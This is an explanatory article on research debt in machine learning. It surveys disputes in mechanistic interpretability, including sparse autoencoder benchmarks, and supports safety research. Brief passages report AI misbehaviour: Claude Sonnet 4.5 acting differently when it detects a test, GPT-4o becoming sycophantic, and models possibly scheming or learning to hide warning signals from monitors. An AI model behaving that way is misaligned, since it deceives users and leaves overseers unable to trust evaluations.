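# Research debt in machine learning: why expert disagreements persist and what could resolve them

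## What is research debt, and how do unresolved disagreements add to it?

Research debt is the work a field leaves undone when it fails to explain, digest and reconcile its results. Later researchers have to make up for it, mostly with their own time. *Research Debt*, a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in the online journal *Distill*, popularized the term. They used it for ideas that specialists publish but never explain well. The term also fits a situation they did not discuss, in which two groups of experts publish conflicting results and nobody works out which group is right or how both could be. Everyone who enters the field afterwards then has to deal with the conflict alone.

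Machine learning is prone to both problems. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes a field where new methods arrive quickly and authoritative sources are lacking. The disagreements are easiest to see in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Olah has since become one of the best-known researchers in this area. It is young, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) still calls it arguably "pre-paradigmatic", with work left to do on what counts as an explanation.

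### The comparison with technical debt

Programmers used the debt metaphor before researchers did. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared releasing first-draft code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up the work if the team soon rewrites the code. Otherwise, every minute programmers spend on not-quite-right code counts as interest. He also observed that when a large debt goes unpaid, nobody can master the whole program any more, and programmers retreat into extreme specialisation.

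Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, uses an example to show when to tidy a messy program before adding to it. Suppose a new feature takes four days to add to a tidy program and six to a messy one. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days needed to tidy the program are the principal. Tidying first takes longer for a single feature (nine days against six) but saves a day over three similar features (17 against 18).

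Olah and Carter apply the comparison to science and list four forms of research debt, which LessWrong's *distillation and pedagogy* reprints. Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation, so readers struggle to understand it. Undigested ideas are still in the rough form in which someone first found them, without the analogies and language that would make them easy. Bad abstractions and notation are early conventions that stuck, such as calling an object with extra electrons negative or, as Olah and Carter agree with some people, using pi as the circle constant. Noise builds up because papers appear faster than anyone can filter them. Most authors also explain badly, so readers struggle to get even the one-sentence summary that would show whether a paper matters. Olah and Carter think experts feel the debt mainly as noise.

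An idea can be correct but still undigested. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, give a recent example from mathematics. OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. A month later, while mathematicians were still digesting the long manuscript, the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems. Software can check that a formal proof establishes the statement somebody encoded, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the intended problem and what the proof adds to anyone's understanding.

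Olah and Carter describe distillation as the opposite of research debt. It means reworking an idea until it is easier to understand, often by changing its concepts or notation, and they insist that this can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. Lucy Keer, who had finished a physics thesis and wanted to leave academia, recognised herself in the description. Her reply, drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), portrays distillers as people who keep returning to the same ideas while their colleagues compete for new results, and who tend to drop out of a profession that rewards only that competition.

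### What it costs researchers to follow one another

Olah and Carter's complaint about bad writing rests on an argument about the effort of making an idea understood, which they call interpretive labour. The explainer and the learners share this effort, and the less the explainer does, the more each learner has to do. Because one explanation can serve many readers, an hour of the explainer's work can save readers far more than an hour in total. By the essay's count, more than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves roughly 30 hours.

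For a group of researchers who all try to understand one another, the essay gives each member's cost as growing like

a + bN

where a is the effort that a researcher spends on explaining their own work, b is the effort needed to understand one colleague's, and N is the number of researchers. (Strictly it should be N − 1, since nobody has to study their own papers. The essay rounds, and the arithmetic below does too.)

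The following numbers are invented. Say that a quick write-up takes its author 20 hours and costs each reader 5. A careful one takes 50 hours and costs each reader 3. Each researcher then spends, in a year:

| | Group of 10 | Group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick write-ups (a = 20, b = 5) | 70 hours | 1,020 hours |
| Careful write-ups (a = 50, b = 3) | 80 hours | 650 hours |

In the group of 10, explaining more carefully takes each person 30 more hours of writing and saves them only 20 hours of reading. In the group of 200, the same extra writing saves each person 400 hours. Extra explanation saves time overall when the added writing time is less than the reading time saved per colleague multiplied by the group size, N. With these figures, that means any group larger than 15.

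The formula also shows how a field splits into specialties. If each researcher has at most 500 hours a year for all this, N cannot exceed (500 − a)/b, which is 96 people with quick write-ups and 150 with careful ones. A field of 200 is too big either way. Olah and Carter expect researchers to protect themselves as Cunningham saw programmers do, by specialising and following only a narrower area. With quick write-ups, this imaginary field would split into at least three groups unable to keep up with one another's work, while careful write-ups could reduce that to two.

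This is a rough sketch, because Olah and Carter don't measure a or b, real researchers skim, and some ideas stay hard however long the author works on the explanation. The formula also doesn't show who spends the time and who saves it. In the group of 200, an author who is the only one to put in the extra work loses 30 hours and saves colleagues about 400, but gets none of those 400 hours back.

### Debt from results that nobody has reconciled

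The 2017 essay is about missing explanation, so counting unreconciled results as research debt extends the idea and needs a defence. The best defence is that, in both cases, every reader has to repeat work that one person could do once and publish. But a good writer can supply a missing explanation from what specialists already know, while reconciling two conflicting results may take a new experiment, however clearly each result is explained.

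Language models contain attention heads, components that let the model draw on earlier parts of a text while it processes the current one. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared published descriptions like this one with the hypotheses of AI agents that run their own interpretability experiments. An agent's experiments on this head did not consistently show the expected pattern. When the team then checked 150 examples from a large text collection, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The agent or the published label could be wrong, but possibly neither is, since the label came from work on one narrow task and the check used general text.

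Here is an invented example of what could happen if nobody follows this up. One group builds a tool for tracing a model's errors, assuming that the head attends to the preceding word. Another group publishes a map of the same model in which the head has a different function. Both papers are competent, and both attract follow-up work. A student who arrives two years later has to learn the original claim, the objection to it, the tool and the map before discovering that she can't combine the tool's results with the map, because the two start from incompatible premises. If 200 newcomers each spend 40 hours finding this out, the total is 8,000 hours. If someone had spent 300 hours resolving the question in a paper that takes three hours to read, the total, including the newcomers' reading time, would have been 900 hours.

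Such losses are hard to document. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes on mechanistic interpretability, warns of incorrect conclusions and of traps "that can waste hundreds of hours". This is one beginner's impression, and partly second-hand, but it does describe the relevant kind of loss.

Celik and Al-Hashimi, who write about unchecked AI output in research, say an unresolved claim becomes debt when something else uses it as a premise. A speculative idea does no harm while everyone can see that it is speculative and nothing depends on it. The same test works for disagreements between people. Two rival readings of an attention head do little harm while they are presented side by side. They create debt once a tool or a map relies on one of them, and the debt grows with every paper that builds on that tool or map.

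The 300-hour paper in the invented example would be a synthesis, which compares all the evidence on a question and states what it supports, where experts differ and why. Its author would want to find a crux, a question whose answer would change what someone in the disagreement believes about the main issue. Suppose the researchers who named the head would withdraw the name if they learned that it behaves differently on ordinary text. Then its behaviour on ordinary text is a crux for them. If they meant the name to cover only one type of sentence, the 42% figure will not change their minds, and the argument is about how to use a word. Interpretability researchers also use the term, as in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, where one participant hopes that the exchange will end in "concrete cruxes".

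### Where the metaphor is weak

A borrower pays the interest on a loan, but when a researcher publishes a half-explained result, the extra work of understanding it falls mostly on strangers who come later. Research debt also has no lender to demand repayment, which may be part of why it can persist for so long.

Interest on a bank loan builds up over time, whereas Fowler points out that messy code creates extra work only when a programmer has to work on it. By the same reasoning, a forgotten dispute about a method that everyone has abandoned does no harm, and resolving it would waste the field's effort.

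Research debt also can't be measured directly. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) describes an attempt to measure the software equivalent at Google. The company's engineers were asked which kinds of technical debt were slowing them down, and the researchers then looked for signs of three of those kinds in records of the engineers' work. None of the 117 metrics they tried predicted the engineers' reports on its own, and their linear models explained less than 1% of the variation in those reports. Models that combined the metrics were usually right when they flagged a problem but missed at least three-quarters of the problems that engineers reported. Jaspan and Green suspect that no such metric exists for some kinds of debt, because the debt is a gap between the current code and a better version that someone has to imagine. Research debt is even harder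 to measure because a field's experts may disagree about what the better state would be. Any figure for the research debt of a whole field, including the estimate in hours above, is therefore a guess.

Some research debt is sensible. Olah and Carter find it natural for young ideas to go through a stage of debt, as prototypes do in engineering, and object only when researchers stop there. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article for computing professionals, grants that the reasons for taking on technical debt are "not all bad". Celik and Al-Hashimi add that science would halt if researchers had to verify everything first. A field that forces early agreement can also lose a rival view that it will need later. How much debt to accept is a matter of judgement. In Fowler's experience, software teams accept far too much because they expect neglect to take months to slow them down, when it begins to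 do so within weeks. Nobody has shown whether research fields slow down as quickly.

### The vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability

Learning the vocabulary is part of the work of entering this field. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the subject, began as its author's personal reference for keeping track of the jargon. Five terms are enough to follow most of the disputes.

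When a network processes an input, each of its artificial neurons takes a numerical value called its activation. A **feature** is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally, such as "this text is about cats", though they dispute the exact definition. Features seldom match single neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's toy example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Using combinations this way lets a network represent many more concepts than it has neurons.

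A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether those activations carry some piece of information. For example, if a model has three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 over many texts about cats, those numbers define a direction. A basic probe measures how closely the activations on a new text point the same way.

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an auxiliary network that instead learns a large dictionary of items and rewrites the activations as a combination of a few of them. It must be able to rebuild the original activations from those few items alone. Researchers then inspect the items and try to work out what each one stands for, hoping they are features.

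A **circuit** is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism for a particular behaviour, such as a few attention heads that together complete one type of sentence. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in its training, so it is unclear whether the same circuit would appear in other models or at other points in training.

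Researchers often test a proposed circuit with **activation patching**, in which they replace an internal activation with one from another input and see how the output changes. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model again on the same words, but replaces the activation at one place in the network with one recorded from a sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes to "Rome", the activation at that place affects the answer. A successful probe is weaker evidence of such an effect, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

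## What do researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree about?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree about what the basic parts of a neural network are, how much of a network they should try to understand, what makes an explanation good, and whether their work will make AI systems safer in time. The answer to each question would change what some of them work on. Experiments can help answer some of these questions, but others depend partly on what people mean by a word, or on how they want to divide a small number of researchers between projects. Researchers also often discuss whether the field has a paradigm, but that question affects their work much less.

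### Does the field have a paradigm?

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", an idea that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In his account, a new field has no agreed theories or methods until researchers gather around a dominant set, called a paradigm. They then solve puzzles within the paradigm until too many results fail to fit, which leads to a crisis and eventually to a new paradigm. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that the field never went through the early stage, and that it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units could produce thought.

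His evidence is a list of parallels. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things and can spread one representation over many neurons. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. Activation patching resembles experiments in which neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain to see what changes. The two fields also consider similar results worthwhile. Neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

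Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers had to convince sceptics that trained networks contained any understandable structure. They found plenty, but also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with research on superposition, the use of overlapping combinations of neurons to represent features. Sparse autoencoders became its main tool. He thought that by 2025 this wave was in crisis too. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger autoencoders kept splitting one feature into several narrower ones, and results on practical tasks were mixed.

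Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, agreed with much of this in a comment on the essay, but asked whether the average researcher would do anything differently if the field had a poor paradigm rather than none. He suspected that people who call the field "pre-paradigmatic" usually mean that it currently has no good paradigm. Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question mattered much for what anyone should do. He thought that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount. He also accepted that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

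The paradigm question is therefore not a crux for either of them. Two people can accept every fact in this history and still answer it differently if one counts any inherited framework as a paradigm and the other counts only a framework that works. Both men think the field may lack the right framework for studying intelligent systems, but Sharkey guessed that he would place current ideas closer to that framework than Shai would. This substantive disagreement could affect where each of them looks next.

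### What is the basic unit of a network?

Most second-wave research treats directions in activation space, like the "cat" direction in the earlier probe example, as the basic units. On this view, researchers should find the directions that correspond to features and then work out how the network connects them.

Sharkey and his collaborators start from the network's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits the parameters into components that add up to the original:

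θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

where θ is the complete list of parameters and each P is a list of the same length. Infinitely many sets of components satisfy this equation. The researchers want a set in which each component is as simple as possible and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Suppose that one component stores the fact that the sky is blue. On any input that doesn't call for this fact, they should be able to delete the component without changing the output. They call components of this kind mechanisms, and they define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

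Sharkey expects this approach to remove several of the second wave's problems. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can grow without limit, so its features can keep splitting, whereas parameter components have to add up to the original network, which limits how finely anyone can divide them. Shai was not convinced that the idea was so different. He replaced parameters with activations in the essay's explanation of what was new, and found that he could make the same case for an "Activation Decomposition" that nobody would call a new paradigm. He added that people who call features the basic unit often already assume that a representation counts only if the network uses it.

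In reply, Sharkey pointed out that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He expected it to resemble the work whose problems it was meant to solve, but to clear up some confusion about words such as "feature" and "circuit". The case for it is still mostly theoretical. He conceded in the essay that existing methods were not yet robust enough, and did not work on large enough models, to show that they solve these problems in practice.

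There may also be no single correct unit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without treating one level as the real one. They would judge each way of dividing a network by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change the network's behaviour. By that standard, feature splitting may not be a defect, since a small and a large dictionary could describe the same network at different levels of detail. They also note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the thing it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When two people argue about a model's features, one may be asking what the model represents while the other is asking how the model represents it.

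Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want to predict coarse statistics of a network and its training rather than look for the network's parts, much as physicists can describe a gas without following every particle. They regard this as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology, and expect each to help the other.

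Experiments could partly settle the choice between directions and parameter components. Parameter decomposition would have a stronger case if it worked on large models, especially if its components did not split as features do. The case for replacing dictionaries would be weaker if better ones learned features that did not split. But the dispute is also partly conceptual, because two sound methods can explain the same network differently, and neither result would show that a network has only one correct decomposition.

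### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wants to understand neural networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares this to finding a software bug with a proper debugger instead of printing out a few values at a time. The debugger reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He thinks a full understanding would help most when rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming. He also thinks it is more likely to carry over to future AI systems than a fix that works for unknown reasons.

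Gao answers the charge that this goal is too vague by arguing that researchers can measure progress towards it. They can replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from their written explanations of its features, and check whether the model still performs well. They can also alter the parts of the model that a proposed circuit leaves out and check whether the behaviour persists. He admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to begin with weaker ones.

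Gao also points to recent progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a certain type of sentence. The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 team studied an existing one.

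Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, has turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that they think matter directly for the safe development of advanced AI (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for future problems and which researchers can test on today's models. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these fail.

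In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of being tested, which made its safety evaluations harder to interpret. Researchers suppressed this awareness by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations, then observed how the model behaved. This simple technique worked better than more complex ones and did not require a full explanation of how the model recognised a test. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda once shared the field's most ambitious vision but now considers it "probably dead".

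Whether that is true depends on what full understanding means, and a commenter on Gao's post considered several definitions. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because the model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. If that person may study the model afresh for each question, they still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. If a well-supported answer without proof is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. Even those answers are hard to get, partly because when researchers disable one component, others can compensate. Still, the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and thought that the two of them might not disagree much about what to do. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible.

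Another commenter on the same post thought that a deeper understanding of models might be harder to evade than pragmatic methods. These methods typically find a warning signal inside a model and then use it to make the model safer, which may teach the model to hide the signal. The commenter guessed that people who want to abandon the ambitious programme mainly doubt that it can succeed in time. Someone who expects to have ten years and a lot of help from AI should find it more promising than someone who expects to have three. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to this kind of planning altogether, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for.

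The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Nanda's team wants more researchers to take the pragmatic approach, while Gao wants the field not to give up on the ambitious one. The field can do both, but it has few researchers to divide between them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach.

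Researchers also have more than these two camps to choose from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes and rates six research orientations. In its table, "robustness to deception" means how well an approach would work on a model that conceals things.

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
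| Pragmatic | Make models safer without a complete explanation | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's computations completely | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how structure forms during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and steer what training will produce | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
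| Automated | Let software find and describe features and circuits | Short | Medium | Low |

The "high" for ambitious work presumably describes what a complete explanation would offer, since Barez and colleagues say that such work still gets its results mainly from small, controlled settings. They don't consider any orientation best for every purpose, and they note that researchers can combine orientations. They regard the question of how to divide resources among the six as open but not technical.

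### What makes an explanation good?

Suppose a model translating from English to Spanish always makes "the doctor" masculine. Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice, but in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If it stands for "male", the neuron only passes on the person's gender. Testing the model on a sentence about a man with another job could separate the two explanations, but more examples like the training data could not.

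Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use a case like this to argue that explanations should meet scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up again in repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be predictive, which means that it tells researchers in advance what the model will do under new conditions. They score four families of methods:

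| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must base its output on concepts that experts have labelled, such as the visible signs of arthritis in an X-ray. "Attention" refers to explanations based on which words a model attends to. None of the four families meets all three standards. The scores are judgements, so other researchers could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

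Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, ask instead what an explanation allows people to do. They call an insight actionable if it informs a decision outside interpretability research that nobody would otherwise have made. They consider work more actionable if it specifies the action precisely and tests whether the action helps. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. On one benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning (further training) often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

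Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers, so this is not a dispute between two hostile camps. Orgad and colleagues also want interventions to have the effects that an explanation predicts, and findings to carry over to other models. Lee and colleagues regard falsifiability and reproducibility as necessary for action, but not sufficient. If that is right, researchers do not have to choose between the standards.

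One of their own examples makes this doubtful. A project called Sieve used sparse autoencoders to change how a model handled regular expressions (search patterns for text) in code, although sparse autoencoders are marked "no" for reproducibility in the table above. An unreliable family of methods can apparently still produce something useful. Conversely, a well-tested explanation of a tiny network can have no practical use. David Bau, another interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will become useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every project to lead to action immediately.

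This crux is partly conceptual and partly about priorities, because no experiment can establish what explanations are for. Researchers could still test how far the standards conflict. They could modify models using explanations that pass strict scientific tests and explanations that fail them, then see which modifications keep working on new inputs. If the explanations that passed consistently led to better modifications, researchers would have less to disagree about.

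### Will interpretability make AI safer in time?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a race between interpretability and AI's growing abilities. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bets strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, like an MRI scan for AI. But he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, reliable diagnosis could arrive three to nine years after the systems for which it matters most.

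Amodei thinks partial progress in interpretability is useful because each advance makes some problems easier to find. Anthropic also has a nearer-term goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei supports export controls on computer chips partly because a one- or two-year lead over China might give researchers more time. How much safety interpretability provides in time therefore depends on politics and the speed of AI progress, as well as the research itself.

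Others doubt that interpretability will help much at all. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers six kinds of sceptic. Some think that nobody can interpret large networks in a meaningful way. He replies that these are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on harder ones. The comparison is weaker if, as Olah likes to say, AI systems are grown more than they are built. Other sceptics see no need for theory in an engineering field, and Potts replies that structural engineers need models of wind. Others regard interpretability as mere analysis and credit another field with any improvement it leads to. He thinks they define interpretability too narrowly.

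Potts responds to sceptics who say that the research has not improved AI by listing cases in which it has. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of language model. He also responds to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods on a large scale eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts argues that interpretability research does not have to produce methods built on human knowledge. Studies of how language models keep track of word order, for instance, led to methods that scaled better than the old ones.

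The doubts Potts finds hardest to answer are about whether interpretability helps with safety. In 2025, OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of circuits or features. Potts concludes that he still has no example of interpretability succeeding in safety. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

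His verdict depends partly on what he counts as interpretability. He includes informal analysis of networks when he discusses improvements to AI, but not in the GPT-4o case. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, later in 2025, is a better candidate for a success, because researchers changed the model's internal activations to get a more informative safety test. Even so, Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the serious failures that behavioural methods miss.

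Of the four cruxes, this one is the most empirical. A convincing success would be for researchers to look inside a model and find a dangerous tendency that thorough behavioural testing had missed. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and interpretability tools helped some of them, but they might have succeeded without that help. To find out, the organisers would have to give the same model to comparable teams with and without the tools.

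## What did the dispute over sparse autoencoders settle?

The dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) established that they are usually not the best way to detect or control a concept researchers can already name. It left open whether the items in an SAE's dictionary are features the network itself uses or just a convenient way of sorting its activations. Few disputes in mechanistic interpretability have produced as many direct comparisons with simpler methods, so this one is a good test of how much experiments can resolve.

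### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations at one place in a model and computes a number for every item in the dictionary. Most of these numbers are zero. Each item also has a direction, and the decoder multiplies the directions by the numbers and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

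Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and z holds the numbers for the m items. W, b and the directions d are values that the SAE learns, and f is a function that turns low values into zeros. (Most versions also add a constant to the reconstruction.) Training adjusts the learned values to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

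The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many items or using them strongly. Researchers choose λ to set how much the penalty counts.

A model with two neurons might have an SAE with three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the SAE can rebuild them exactly as 3d₁ + 4d₂ or as 5d₃. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. If the texts that activate d₃ are all about cats, researchers will label it "cat".

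This penalty also makes the SAE understate how strongly a feature is present. Reducing the third item's number from 5 to 4.95, for example, adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Barez and colleagues describe several newer designs that avoid this shrinkage. One of them, the top-k SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k highest numbers. If the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5 for the three items and k is 1, only the 5 remains.

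Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 items on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That layer has 2,304 activations for each token, and the SAEs used between 80 and 320 items on average to rebuild them. Nobody can label so many items by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate an item most and ask it for a description.

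Researchers have to show separately that an item stands for a single concept and that the model uses it, because the loss measures neither. Most of the dispute is about whether they have shown this.

### What Anthropic's results led people to expect

In 2023, Anthropic trained SAEs on a tiny language model and found features with clear meanings, such as Arabic text and DNA sequences. In 2024, it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the chatbot brought the bridge into all its answers.

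Many researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list nearly everything a model represents, with one clear concept per item. Researchers could then search the list for dangerous concepts and turn those down. The Anthropic results made this seem plausible but did not test it. Finding many clear items does not show that the list is complete, and the bridge demonstration did not compare turning up an item with asking the model to talk about the bridge.

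### Tests against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a large scale. Its co-authors include Christopher Potts, who defended interpretability research in general against its sceptics. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of SAEs that Google had already published. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its replies to ordinary instructions. Another language model then scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

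The team also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, item chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
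| SAE, item chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only a small number of extra parameters. Difference in means takes the average activations on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Both need labelled examples, and AxBench supplied 144 for each concept.

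SAEs did badly at steering even though the concepts came from their own labels. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, while SAEs scored 0.19 or less. Wu and colleagues warn that the labels are partly to blame, because the automatic system that wrote them tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The detection results support this. When the team ignored the labels and used the examples to choose the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still no better than counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

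Kantamneni and colleagues ran another large test of detection in 2025. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Kantamneni's team trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the SAE's version of them. They suspected that an SAE might help when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but the SAE classifier did not do better in any of these cases.

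In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Its main case study tested whether classifiers could detect harmful intent in kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. Ordinary probes did this well, and classifiers built on SAE items did much worse. The team also based its decision on failed attempts at other practical tasks, including making a model forget chosen knowledge, and on its finding that SAEs miss some features and "absorb" others. Absorption means that a general item sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. An item for animals might not respond to rabbits, for example, if the dictionary also has an item for rabbits.

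Everyone accepted the result of the harmful-intent test, but they had not agreed beforehand what it would mean, and they drew different lessons from it. The DeepMind team saw the wide gap between the SAE and ordinary probes as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, though its members disagreed about how much weight the test deserved. One interpretability researcher objected that even a perfect dictionary might lose, because the test measured whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts. On that view, losing to ordinary probes should lower hopes for interpretability as a whole, not just for SAEs.

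### Better labels, better steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench and replaced the automatic labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE items that were active in posts with a given tag. They dropped rare tags and items that showed little sign of influencing the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

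Steering with these items on Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score and equalled it on several forums, though prompting was still better. When the two researchers steered with 100 random items under their original labels, the scores were about as poor as AxBench had reported. AxBench's low score was therefore real, but it came partly from the choice of items and labels, so it does not show the best an SAE can do.

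However, the two experiments tested slightly different things. AxBench drew its concepts at random from the published labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had already found a well-matched item. They showed that an SAE contains some items that steer well, but someone who wants to control a particular behaviour also needs the SAE to have a good item for that behaviour.

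They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all items, while they chose one for each item. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept. A reader who relies only on the later paper could easily attribute some of the improvement to a difference that didn't exist.

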